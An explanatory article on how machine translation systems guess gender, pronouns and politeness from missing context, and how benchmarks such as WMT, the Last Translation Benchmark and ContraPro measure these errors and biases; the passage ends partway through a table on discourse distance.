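# Context errors and gender and racial bias in machine translation

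## How translation systems work and what they have to guess

Machine translation software turns a text in one language (the source text) into a text in another (the target text). Languages differ in what they require a speaker to state, so a translation often has to specify something the source text leaves out, such as a doctor's sex or what "it" refers to. A human translator can find the missing information, ask someone, or word the sentence to avoid specifying it. A translation system normally chooses whatever its training makes most likely. A context error is a mistake the system makes because the information it needed was outside the words it was working from. Bias is a tendency for the system's choices to lean the same way over many sentences, for instance towards men or towards insulting words for one ethnic group.

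### Building a translation word by word

Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network trained on sentences paired with their translations. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function gives high probability to translations that people wrote. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) trained their network on 348 million words of paired English and French text from the European Parliament, the United Nations, news commentary and the web. The network picks up whatever habits the translators of those texts had.

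The quantity that it learns is p(target | source), the probability of a target sentence given the source sentence. Nobody can score every possible sentence, so the method splits the probability into one factor per word, as Maruf, Saleh and Haffari (2019), in *A Survey on Document-level Neural Machine Translation*, set out:

p(target | source) = p(word 1 | source) × p(word 2 | word 1, source) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2, source) × …

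The system produces a translation one word at a time. One part of the network, the encoder, first converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, one list per word, each of which also carries some information about the surrounding words. Another part, the decoder, uses these lists to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the translation. The system picks a word, adds it to the output, and computes new probabilities for the next word, until it picks a marker for the end of the sentence. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the source words that are relevant to the word being chosen. Bahdanau and colleagues illustrate this with "the man". English "the" may become *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'* in French, depending on the noun that follows. Their network gave weight to both English words and correctly produced *l'homme*.

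A small example with invented numbers shows how a guess gets in. Take "The doctor was tired", going into German. Suppose the network gives *Der* (masculine "the") a probability of 0.6 as the first word and *Die* (feminine) 0.4. After *Der* it gives *Arzt*, a male doctor, 0.9, and after *Die* it gives *Ärztin*, a female doctor, 0.9 too. The masculine opening scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the feminine one 0.36. The remaining words, *war müde*, are the same either way. The system prints *Der Arzt war müde*, and the reader has no sign that there was a fairly close rival. (Taking the likeliest word every time can also make a lean in the training data stronger in the output.)

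Greedy decoding chooses the top word at each step and discards the rest. It fails when a promising first word leads into a poor sentence, so most systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and returns the one with the best overall score. Maruf and colleagues report that a beam of four is significantly better than greedy decoding but runs 25% to 50% slower. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives four to ten as the typical width in working services, and notes that beyond some point a wider beam makes translations worse. A wider search does not help if the network gives the highest probability to a wrong translation.

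According to Maruf and colleagues, almost all neural systems translated each sentence independently until a few years before 2019. These systems could not use the previous sentence, even when it contained the information they had to guess.

A large language model (LLM) is a general text-generating network that can translate on request. It produces a translation one word or piece of a word at a time, using probabilities that depend on the whole input and the translation so far. The input includes the user's instructions, the source text, and any notes or sample translations. The source text can be a whole document, and the instructions can supply what it omits, for example that the doctor is a woman or that a letter should address the client formally. This information makes the right word more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Many LLM services also choose words partly at random, according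 to these probabilities, so the same request can produce two different translations.

### What the large services run on

Before 2016, the big public services relied on statistical systems that split a sentence into words and short phrases and could consider only a few words at a time. Google switched its Chinese-to-English translation to a neural network in September 2016, according to *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. In November it switched translation between English and eight other languages, which made up more than 35% of all queries, according to Google's *Found in translation*. Microsoft switched all its speech translation the same month (Microsoft, 2016). Facebook completed its switch in early August 2017, according to *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations* (Meyer, 2017). The Facebook system handled 4.5 billion translations a day, many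 of them posts and comments that the site translated automatically, according to Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation*.

The move to LLMs is more recent and still partial. DeepL, a translation company, released an LLM built for translation in July 2024 (Gilbane, *DeepL launches LLM focused on translation quality and performance*, 2024). On 12 December 2025, Google added text translation by Gemini, its family of general models, to Google Translate in the United States and India, for English paired with nearly 20 languages (Yao, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, 2025). Since February 2026, the app has also offered alternative wordings with tips on when to use each (Sheets, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, 2026). Some systems fall between the two types. The models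 in Google's *TranslateGemma*, for instance, specialize in translation but are built from a general model, Gemma 3.

Businesses that build translation into their own software often have to choose between NMT and an LLM. In Microsoft's Azure Translator, NMT was still the default in June 2026 and an LLM was an option, according to Microsoft's *REST API guide* (2026). The LLM option accepts up to five sample translations and has settings for tone and gender. However, each piece of text in a request can be only a tenth as long as NMT allows, which limits the context the LLM can use. Microsoft suggests reserving LLMs for work that needs tone control or richer context and leaving bulk traffic on NMT where appropriate. Doss (2025) acknowledges in *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)* that LLMs also often take longer. "Machine translation" in 2026 can therefore mean either technology,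 and anyone judging a translation should find out which one produced it and what input it had.

Each month, more than 1 billion people use Google to translate about 1 trillion words in total, including through Google Search and phone cameras. These are the company's own figures for April 2026, published in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). The service handles almost 250 languages. Its most common direction is from English, which rarely marks gender in words for jobs, to Spanish, which usually does.

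### What different languages oblige a speaker to state

Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for he, she and it, and Hungarian has one, *ő*, for he and she. Linguists call such languages genderless. Translation from English into these languages loses the distinction between he and she, and translation into English has to add it or work around it. For example, the Turkish sentence *O bir doktor* can be translated as "He is a doctor", "She is a doctor", or a workaround such as "They are a doctor".

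German and French give every noun a gender, including nouns for things. In German a spoon is masculine (*der Löffel*), a fork feminine (*die Gabel*) and a knife neuter (*das Messer*), and a pronoun that replaces one of these nouns has to match it. Grammatical gender has no connection with sex for objects, but for people it usually follows sex. *Der Lehrer* can mean a male teacher or, by tradition, a teacher of either sex, while *die Lehrerin* is always a woman. French adjectives and many French participles also change their endings to match gender. English has "he" and "she" but only one form each of "teacher", "friend" and "tired", so it often leaves a person's sex unstated.

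Korean and Japanese speakers can drop the subject of a sentence when the listener can work it out. In Japanese, *tsukareta*, "got tired", may refer to the speaker, her brother or the whole office. English needs a subject, so the translation system has to supply one.

Many languages also mark politeness. French has *tu* for a friend and *vous* for a stranger, and German has *du* and *Sie*. English uses "you" for both, so the word doesn't show which form to use in translation. In Korean and Japanese, the verb ending reflects the speaker's relationship to the listener, so a translation system has to choose a level of politeness even for a remark about the weather.

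### Eight words into French and German

The passage "The doctor put it down. She was tired." uses common words and simple grammar, but a translator needs answers to several questions before writing it in French or German.

| English | What the translator must know | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Man or woman? | *le médecin* or *la médecin* | *der Arzt* or *die Ärztin* |
| it | Which noun does "it" replace, and what gender does that noun have? | *l'a posé* for a pen (*le stylo*), *l'a posée* for a cup (*la tasse*) | *ihn* for a pen (*der Stift*), *sie* for a cup (*die Tasse*), *es* for a book (*das Buch*) |
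| put down | Laid flat, set upright, or, if "it" is a sick dog, killed painlessly? | *poser*, or *piquer* for the dog | *hinlegen*, *abstellen* or *einschläfern* |
| put (past tense) | A novel, or someone talking? | *posa* or *a posé* | *legte hin* or *hat hingelegt* |
| She | The doctor, or another woman? | *elle* in both cases, but the answer affects *le* or *la* above | *sie* in both cases, but the answer affects *der* or *die* above |

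The pronoun "she" is the best evidence of the doctor's gender, but it is not conclusive. If "it" is a baby that the doctor has just taken from its exhausted mother, then "she" is the mother and the doctor could be a man. Most readers will assume that "she" is the doctor, and they will usually be right. A system that translates one sentence at a time cannot make that assumption, because it finishes translating "The doctor put it down" before it processes "She". It may well produce the masculine *Der Arzt* and then *Sie war müde*. Both sentences would be correct German, but a reader would take them to describe two different people.

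Translating the passage into Turkish would avoid most of these questions, but the translation would no longer show that one of the people in it is a woman, because Turkish pronouns don't mark gender. Translating it into Korean would raise a new question about who is being addressed, because Korean verb endings depend on the speaker's relationship to the listener.

### Where the answer can be found

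Tests of translation systems treat a wrong choice differently according to where the missing information was.

Sometimes a sentence contains all the information needed to choose the right word, so a mistake can't be blamed on missing context. "My sister is a doctor" requires *Ärztin* in German, and no further context could change that. The choice between *le* and *l'* before *homme* also depends only on the sentence itself.

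The information needed to translate a sentence correctly is often elsewhere in the document or in common knowledge. Maruf and colleagues give an Urdu passage about a grandmother who has had another attack of illness. Urdu pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", and the Urdu word for "attack" has other meanings, so the sentence reporting the attack is clear only in context. When they used Google Translate in 2019, it translated the pronoun as "he" and the attack as a "visit". In another of their examples, machine-translated from Chinese, a sentence about a "Twitter Move Car" feature reads like human work on its own, but the text later calls the same feature "WeChat Move". Giving the system more of the document can help in these cases, but not with a sentence such as "The German chancellor flew to Washington in 2010". The correct German word is the feminine *Bundeskanzlerin* because Angela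 Merkel held the office. The rest of the document may not mention that, so the system must have learned it in training.

Sometimes no amount of context can settle a person's gender. "We are looking for a doctor to join our practice", for example, refers to nobody in particular. It is a gender-ambiguous source, meaning a text that does not state or imply a person's gender. A German translation can give both forms or use neutral wording. If it gives only *Arzt* (masculine) or only *Ärztin* (feminine), it adds a gender that the source does not specify, though a checker cannot point to a fact that it gets wrong.

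The same sentence can move between these cases depending on what the user submits. In a letter signed by Dr Anna Weiss, the signature makes the doctor's gender clear in "The doctor will call you on Monday". If the user pastes only that sentence into a translation box, the system cannot tell whether the doctor is a man or a woman. Anyone who reports an error should therefore record how much text the system received.

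### Error and bias

An error occurs in one sentence, whereas bias in translation is a systematic tendency that can only be established across many. If a system translates a hundred English sentences about doctors of unstated gender into German, a single masculine *Arzt* is not evidence of bias, because a system choosing gender at random could also produce it. If 97 of the hundred come out masculine, the system has a masculine default, a tendency to choose masculine forms when the source does not settle gender. A reviewer who checked the sentences one at a time might find nothing to correct.

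Bias can also consist of ordinary errors that affect one group more than another. Suppose the source states the doctor's gender, and the system gets it wrong for 2% of male doctors and 20% of female doctors. A bilingual reader can mark each of these errors, and the bias is the gap of 18 percentage points between the two groups. Researchers can test for bias by race, ethnicity or religion in the same way, by translating sentences that differ only in the group they mention and comparing how often the translation adds an insult. An isolated error, such as a changed dose on a prescription, is not bias, though it may do more harm.

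When a sentence has no right answer, the measured bias depends on what the tester counts as unbiased. One tester may expect equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms. Another may expect the forms to match the share of women among real doctors, and a third may count any choice of gender not prompted by the source as an error. These testers can report different amounts of bias from the same hundred translations, so a bias score is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used.

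## How to test a translation for a specific error

Checking a translation system for a specific error, such as referring to female doctors as men, requires a different test from choosing the best system overall. Most published scores suit the second purpose. They average over many sentences, so a rare but serious mistake barely changes them. For example, if a rater gives nineteen passages of a medical leaflet 95 points out of 100 and gives the twentieth, which states the wrong dose, 20 points, the average is still about 91.

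### Scores for overall quality

The oldest automatic metrics still in wide use, BLEU and chrF, compare the output with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU counts the short runs of words they share, and chrF counts runs of characters. Both cost almost nothing to run once somebody has paid for the reference. But most sentences have many good translations, and a correct one may share few words with the reference. Suppose the reference for a sentence about a woman is *Die Ärztin war müde*, "the doctor was tired". The output *Der Arzt war müde* wrongly makes the doctor a man, yet two of its four words match the reference. *Die Ärztin fühlte sich erschöpft*, "the doctor felt exhausted", is correct, but only two of its five words match, so a score based simply on the proportion of matching words would rank it below the wrong translation.

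Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks that learn from past human ratings to predict the score a person would give, and they can recognise a good paraphrase. Some do quality estimation, which needs only the source and the output, so they work on a text that nobody has translated before. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) points out that trained metrics generalise poorly to languages and subjects missing from their training, and that their scores are hard to interpret. A two-point drop might come from a clumsy phrase or from a translation that gets a patient's sex wrong.

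Researchers check automatic scores against human ratings, which usually follow one of two methods. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark each error with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score, with five penalty points for a major error, one for a minor error and a tenth of a point for punctuation. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark the faulty words as major or minor errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. Both methods are slow. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) paid professional translators $40 an hour for ESA ratings. Each passage took a rater about a minute, so each rating cost roughly 68 cents.

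An LLM can do the same job from a written prompt for far less money. Almaghout and colleagues compared four LLMs with human annotators on English–German and Chinese–English translations. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two annotators marked the same errors. Pairs of people reached 0.51, and an LLM paired with a person reached 0.39 to 0.44. The gap was wider on minor errors, where pairs of people reached 0.33 and an LLM paired with a person reached 0.12 to 0.17. For errors labelled "inappropriate for context", agreement was only 0.07 between people and 0.05 or 0.06 between an LLM and a person. The LLMs, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, were not the strongest available when the tests ran in spring 2026. Newer models may do better, but they wouldn't make the human annotators agree with each other more often.

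### Tests aimed at one error

A contrastive test does not need a human rater. The tester gives the network a source text with two translations, one correct and one a copy with a deliberate error, and checks which one the network assigns a higher probability. For "The doctor was tired after her shift", the pair could be *Die Ärztin war nach ihrer Schicht müde* and the same sentence beginning with *Der Arzt*. The network fails if the second gets the higher probability. Writing the pairs takes skilled work, but running thousands of them takes little effort, and each failure points to a known cause. The tester needs access to the network's probabilities, which a web page that only returns a translation does not provide. A network that passes may still use the wrong gender when it produces its own translation.

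A verification rule is a condition that any correct translation of a particular text must meet, such as "the doctor must be a woman". The tester runs the system as a user would, and a person or an LLM reads the output and marks it pass or fail. This works with any translation service. Writing a good rule takes someone who knows both languages. The rule covers only the error its author had in mind, so a translation can pass even if the next line has the wrong date.

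### Harder tests at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large annual comparison of systems, which covered 60 systems in 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that systems had become so capable that the tests had to become harder. The organisers used a model that predicts, from the source text alone, how well systems will translate it. For news, speech and social media, they kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality and threw out any that were merely garbled. For English news they collected only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events.

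The results also showed how far automatic scores can differ from human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained using automatic metrics as a signal of quality, had the best automatic scores for all but one language pair. Human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. The gap was extreme in English to Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Kocmi and colleagues note that quality estimation metrics would probably not detect this, because they usually receive no information about which language the user asked for.

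The human ratings had faults too. A researcher who rechecked the English–Serbian ratings found that raters had missed words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors.

WMT also runs test suites, sets of texts that outside researchers design to test one kind of difficulty. In 2025 an online service listed as ONLINE-G came first on legal terms in English–Icelandic, ninth on sports language and 31st on informal posts full of misspellings. The suites differ in size and scoring, so the exact places mean little. Still, someone choosing a system for legal work would have learned more from the legal suite than from an overall ranking.

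The 2026 conference took place in Budapest on 28 and 29 October. According to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the findings paper has the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", and it mainly adds a new way of using human raters. "Contrastive" here means that raters see several translations of the same source together, a method that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. It is unrelated to contrastive tests. "Dynamic" means that weaker systems get fewer ratings as the results come in. In 2025, about half of the systems in a typical language pair got no human rating. For 2026, WMT (2026) promised a human rating for every system, attached instructions to each text, and announced that ignoring them would count as an error. According to WMT, any references are machine translations that people have corrected or a program has selected. An overlap score against such a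 reference partly measures how much one machine's output resembles another's.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) argue that the WMT26 texts are still too easy and the scores too vague. In one example they cite, people scored four Czech translations of a sporting quotation between 70 and 100, while a metric's scores ranged from 79.5 to 86. The translation that people liked least had the highest metric score. In September 2026 they released the Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of texts that strong systems fail to translate, each with its own verification rules.

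One of its examples is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to go into Czech.

| Translator | Czech for "the two new nurses" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | *Tyto dvě nové sestry* | Fail |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Dvě nové zdravotní sestry* | Fail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *Ty dvě nové zdravotní sestry* | Fail |
| Human | *Dva noví zdravotníci* | Pass |

*Sestra* means both "sister" and "nurse", and *zdravotní sestra* is the fuller name for the job. Both are feminine, as are the forms of "two" and "new" that go with them, so a Czech reader would understand that two women share a men's record. The word "men's" in the same sentence is enough to avoid the mistake. The verification rule rejects *sestra* or any similar word because it implies women. An LLM given the source, the translation and this rule failed all three systems' translations and passed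 the human translator's, and human raters reached the same verdicts. Such a rule is narrow, however. The human translator used *zdravotníci*, which means health workers in general, so that version no longer specifies that the men are nurses, and the rule doesn't check for that.

The examples came from 260 contributors at 177 institutions, who submitted them through a website between May and 1 September 2026. A contributor enters a source text and a correct translation, sees how up to ten systems translate the text, and writes rules that check for their errors. The example can be submitted only if at most two of the ten systems pass all the rules and the contributor's own translation passes too. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that the error matters and that an expert translator could have avoided it with the same information. Contributors needed ten attempts on average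 to find a text that was hard enough. The collection has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, with an average of 1.8 rules each. Most are short written texts, averaging 19 words, and 73% are translated into English. The most common difficulties are metaphors, cultural references and words with several meanings.

Zouhar and colleagues picked 911 of the written examples to compare systems, favouring the hardest. The table shows how often a translation passed all its rules, the score out of 100 from LLM judges that did not have the rules, and the score from a quality estimation version of COMET. The ranges cover six LLMs, each used as both verifier and judge.

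| Translator | Passed all rules | Judge without rules | COMET quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.0–99.9% | 61.9–90.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4–43.8% | 72.1–95.4 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.1–36.1% | 76.4–89.7 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8–16.0% | 72.1–84.9 | 66.5 |
| TranslateGemma | 4.9–8.9% | 57.8–80.5 | 68.8 |
| Google Translate | 1.1–3.7% | 48.3–67.1 | 69.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test. The contributors looked for texts that break translation systems and discarded the rest, so the pass rates do not estimate everyday quality. A pass rate of 3% does not mean that Google Translate gets 97% of ordinary sentences wrong. The full results cover 29 systems available by the summer of 2026, five of which are in the table above. Stronger models have appeared since, but they have no published scores on this set. Google Translate has a single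 entry, although Google now uses Gemini for some of its translations, so the figure may not hold for every version of the service.

Comparing the columns is more useful to someone choosing a test. The judges' instructions defined 65 to 80 points as "good", needing only light proofreading. Most of the judges' scores for the leading systems were in that range or higher, even though those systems had failed most of the examples. All six judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human translators. COMET's quality estimation scored the human translations below all 29 systems. An LLM that translates without noticing why the nurses must be men may well miss the same point when it judges.

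People were also misled, but less easily. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 bilingual raters score 317 of the examples twice, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the raters gave the human translations 81.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. With the rules, the gap grew from about 4 points to 23. Some of the change may come from raters deferring to a contributor's view of what matters in a sentence. However, the raters largely agreed with the LLM verifiers on how the systems ranked, and agreed much less with the judges or metrics.

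Rules also made Gemma 4 favour its own translations less when it acted as a judge. Without rules, it ranked them higher than other judges did, by 28% of the length of the ranking. With rules, the difference fell to 9%.

### What happens when the translator sees the rules

When Zouhar and colleagues added the human-written rules to the translation prompt, the LLMs' average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. So in most cases the models had the vocabulary and grammar they needed, but had failed because they didn't spot the difficulty or resolved it wrongly.

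The 89.8% pass rate depends on rules from somebody who already knows where the error is likely to occur, so it doesn't show what careful prompting alone can achieve. Many of the rules nearly give away the answer. One states that *babka* must mean a pastry, and a model given this rule hardly needs to work out the meaning from context. When the LLMs wrote their own rules before translating, the pass rate reached only 12.9%. A hospital that knows its doctors' names can supply the necessary knowledge, but a traveller photographing a menu usually can't.

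The translations had improved so much that the experiment was also an unplanned test of the metrics. MetricX's quality estimation score fell from 81.7 to 79.7. The score from the LLM judges, which were not given the rules, rose from 68.5 to 86.0, so judges can detect a large improvement even if they miss many individual errors.

### Writing a rule

Suppose a notice to tenants, "Please leave your keys with the super before you move out," has to be translated from American English into French. A "super" is the person who looks after the building, but a system might translate the word as "supermarket" or as the adjective "super." The tester first has to check that the source makes the meaning clear, as the mentions of keys and moving out do here. The benchmark's guide for contributors rejects "We looked for a match" as a test sentence because "match" could relate to fire or sport, but accepts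 it once the sentence mentions starting a fire.

A workable rule is "The super must be the person who looks after the building, not a shop or an adjective." Requiring the word *gardien* would be too strict, because *concierge* is also fine. Requiring an "accurate and natural" translation would be useless, because it leaves the checker with the same vague question as before. If the landlord also wants the formal *vous*, that should go into the instructions for the translation and be checked with a separate rule. Each rule should cover one point so that a failure shows what went wrong.

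The tester should first try the rule on translations whose quality is known: a correct one with *gardien*, a correct one with *concierge*, and a copy with the supermarket in it. If the rule fails either of the correct ones, it needs rewording. The checker, whether a colleague or an LLM, gets the source, the translation, any instructions and a single rule, and answers only "pass" or "fail". Checking a thousand translations with an LLM costs about a dollar, by Zouhar and colleagues' figures. Cheap verifiers make mistakes, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite failed 10% of the human translations in the evaluation set, even though every human translation in the benchmark had passed its rules on entry. A person should therefore review the failures before attributing them to the translation system.

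Passing a rule shows only that one translation of one sentence avoided the error. An LLM's output can vary, so the test is worth running several times and on several sentences that could trigger the same error. Rules also don't always carry over to other languages; a rule about feminine endings, for example, is no use in Chinese. Zouhar and colleagues had an LLM adapt 100 examples to new target languages. Automatic checks removed about half of them, and human reviewers accepted 64% of the rest. Examples that depended on understanding the source text usually still worked in the new language.

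### Faults that show only across a document

A translation can be poor as a whole even if every passage is good. For example, it might translate "tenant" as *locataire* on the first page and *occupant* on the third, or begin a letter politely and end it as if to a friend. Kim and colleagues tested whether the usual evaluation methods detect such inconsistencies. They took 23 English documents from WMT25, with Korean translations by nine systems and a human translator, and made mixed versions by taking successive passages from different translations. Ten professional translators then gave 18,420 ESA ratings to isolated passages, coherent documents and mixed documents.

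The coherent documents averaged 86.1 points and the mixed ones 86.9. Kim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any gap under three points as equivalence. Raters marked 2.31 errors per passage in the coherent documents and 2.37 in the mixed ones. Fourteen automatic metrics, including some that score the whole document at once, also gave the two versions equivalent scores and ranked the systems in the same order.

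The raters could tell the difference. In a separate check, three people saw 102 pairs of passages, one coherent and one mixed, and had to choose which was the work of a single translator. They chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rating form is at fault, because raters use it to score each passage and have no place to judge the document as a whole. Someone who needs consistent terms or a steady tone has to ask about them separately. A verification rule such as "the same French word for 'tenant' throughout" can do that, but the Last Translation Benchmark uses short texts, so it gives little evidence of how reliably an LLM would apply such a rule to thirty pages.

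The study covers one language pair and one rating method. Mixing translators also affects only some features, such as names, terms and levels of politeness. It cannot produce the mistakes a single system makes when it fails to track who "she" refers to, so finding out whether metrics detect a wrong pronoun requires a separate test.

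## Pronouns and other words that depend on earlier sentences

A pronoun's antecedent is the earlier word or phrase it refers to. In "There's a bat in here. It could get tangled in your hair," the antecedent of "it" is "a bat". English uses "it" for almost any object or animal, whereas German needs *er*, *sie* or *es*, depending on the gender of a noun that is often in an earlier sentence. Translators also have to look back to translate repeated names, technical terms and dropped subjects correctly.

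### Why one sentence is not enough

*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) uses the film subtitle "It could get tangled in your hair" as an example. If a system receives only this line, "it" could refer to a bat, as it does in the film, or to something else.

| Earlier line mentions | German noun | Correct translation |
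|---|---|---|
| a bat | *die Fledermaus* (feminine) | *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen* |
| a kite | *der Drachen* (masculine) | *Er könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen* |
| a net | *das Netz* (neuter) | *Es könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen* |

The system receives the same seven English words in all three cases, so it computes the same probabilities and picks the same pronoun, which can be right in only one case. A larger network would do no better, because nothing in the input distinguishes the cases.

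The network usually picks *es*. In the 5.8 million sentence pairs that Müller and colleagues used for training, "it" corresponded to *es* 33% of the time, to *sie* 8% and to *er* 6%. The rest were other words, such as *das*. The figure for *es* includes sentences like "It is raining", where "it" has no antecedent, and the network learns to prefer *es* partly from these.

Access to the previous English sentence helps but may not be enough, because the pronoun's gender depends on the noun used in the translation. In French, a river can be *une rivière* (feminine) or *un fleuve* (masculine). A system given the English word "river" but not its own French translation still has to guess which noun it used.

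### The contrastive tests of 2018

Müller and colleagues' contrastive test, ContraPro, contains 12,000 English subtitles with "it", each paired with a correct German translation and two copies that have the wrong pronoun. The network has to give the correct translation a higher score than both copies. *Er*, *sie* and *es* are each the right answer 4,000 times, so a system that always chose *es* would be right 33% of the time.

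| System (2018) | All | *es* | *sie* | *er* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 44% | 85% | 31% | 17% |
| Best system that also used the previous sentence | 60% | 87% | 48% | 45% |

The one-sentence system did well on *es* and worse than chance on the other two pronouns. It scored above 33% overall partly because a fifth of the examples have the antecedent in the same sentence. Using the previous sentence raised accuracy by 16 percentage points but raised BLEU on the same subtitles only from 19.4 to 20.1, which on its own would give almost no reason to prefer the second system.

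Both systems did better when the antecedent was more than three sentences back than when it was in the previous sentence. This is because *es* was the right answer in 331 of the 442 distant cases, so a system that fell back on *es* scored well. Comparing scores across distances can be misleading unless the mix of right answers is the same at each distance.

*Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller, hand-written English–French set designed to guard against lucky guesses. In one example, a speaker hates flies and a friend offers to kill "it". The set gives four French versions of the first line, two with a feminine noun for the insect and two with a masculine one. Some versions name the wrong creature, such as butterflies, but the pronoun must still match the French noun. A system that ignores the first line gets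 exactly half of the 200 pairs right. The best system got 72.5%, with 100% on masculine singular pronouns but only 40% on feminine singular ones.

A second set of 200 pairs tests word choice. In French, "It's a little steeper than I was expecting" needs *cher* if the speakers are discussing a price and *raide* if they are climbing a hill. The best system scored 57%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

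Progress after that was slow. In *Contrastive Learning for Context-aware Neural Machine Translation Using Coreference Information* (2021), the best system scored 60.5% on ContraPro, compared with about 48% for systems that translated single sentences. ContraPro is also easier than real use in one respect, because it supplies a correct translation of the earlier sentences, while a working system has to rely on its own translations, which may contain mistakes.

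Someone using a translation website can try a rough version of the test by translating "There's a bat in here. It could get tangled in your hair" into German, then replacing "bat" with "kite" and then with "net". If the German pronoun stays the same while the noun changes gender, the system is not using the first sentence. Passing shows only that the system can use the preceding sentence in an easy case.

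### Why longer input did not settle the matter

The obvious remedy was to give systems more of the surrounding text. To learn to use it, an NMT system needs translated documents with their sentences in order, but much of the available data consists of separate sentence pairs. *Divide and Rule* (2021) points out that many languages have no large collection of translated documents. Many researchers settled for the subtitles of TED talks, which contained a couple of hundred thousand sentence pairs.

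Most words in a document can be translated without looking back, and most of the earlier text doesn't help with the few that can't. Training data therefore contains few examples that teach a network to use context. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *You Are What You Train* by varying the share of training examples that depended on an earlier sentence. When they added Spanish examples of context-dependent gender, an LLM's accuracy on such cases rose by 21.5 percentage points from 47.9%. Its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points on the same kind of problem in German, and by 0.5 points on formal and informal address in Spanish. Adding context-dependent examples therefore helps, but the gains seem mostly limited to the language and kind of problem those examples cover.

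LLMs eased the shortage because they also learn from huge amounts of text in a single language. They can also take in whole documents, but they use them unevenly. *Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on LLMs and context, describes an experiment in which models left things out when they translated a long document in one go. They did better when they translated it piece by piece in one conversation, with the earlier pieces still visible. In another experiment in the survey, a model used its own translations as context, and its mistakes in earlier sentences spread to later ones.

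Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Mohammed and Niculae altered and scrambled the context they gave to nine LLMs. Gains in overall document quality did not carry over to pronouns.

In October 2025, Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva (2025) measured the benefit of context directly in *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding*. They had LLMs translate 60 English documents into Brazilian Portuguese and scored how well the pronouns matched those in a human translation. With five earlier sentences and their translations to consult, TowerInstruct 13B, an LLM specialised in translation, went from 32 points out of 100 to 50. Qwen3 14B, a general model, went from 41 to 51. These are real gains, but an older NMT system that saw one sentence at a time scored 45, largely by guessing. (The score also penalises a valid pronoun if the human translator used a different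 one.)

The same experiment suggests that the models could often translate pronouns better than their first answers showed. When TowerInstruct produced 50 translations of each sentence and a program kept the one most similar to the others, its pronoun score rose from 50 to 60. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by altering the network itself. Attention, which weights the words in the input, runs in many parallel units called heads. When the researchers forced certain heads to concentrate on the link between a pronoun and its antecedent, which was already in the input, small LLMs chose the right pronoun more often.

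### Measuring how far back a sentence reaches

Most of these tests look back only a few sentences. In September 2026, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) proposed a way of measuring longer links in *Discourse Dependency*. A program finds the names and pronouns in the English source and counts how many sentences back each one leads:

- If a name in sentence *i* first appeared in sentence *j*, the distance is *i − j*. A first mention counts as 0.
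- If a pronoun in sentence *i* refers to a name in sentence *k*, the distance is *(i − k)* plus that name's own distance from its first mention.
- If the pronoun refers to an ordinary noun in sentence *k*, the distance is *i − k*. If the program finds no antecedent, it counts 1.

The sentence as a whole gets the largest distance of any name or pronoun in it. The study illustrates this with a five-sentence story.

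| Sentence | Links | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. John arrived. | "John": first mention | 0 |
| 2. He looked tired. | "he" to "John" (1) | 1 |
| 3. The manager greeted him. | "him" to "John" (1) | 2 |
| 4. John smiled. | "John" to "John" (1) | 3 |
| 5. She offered him coffee. | "she" to "the manager" (3) = 2; "him" to "John" (4) and on to "John" (1) = 1 + 3 | 4 |

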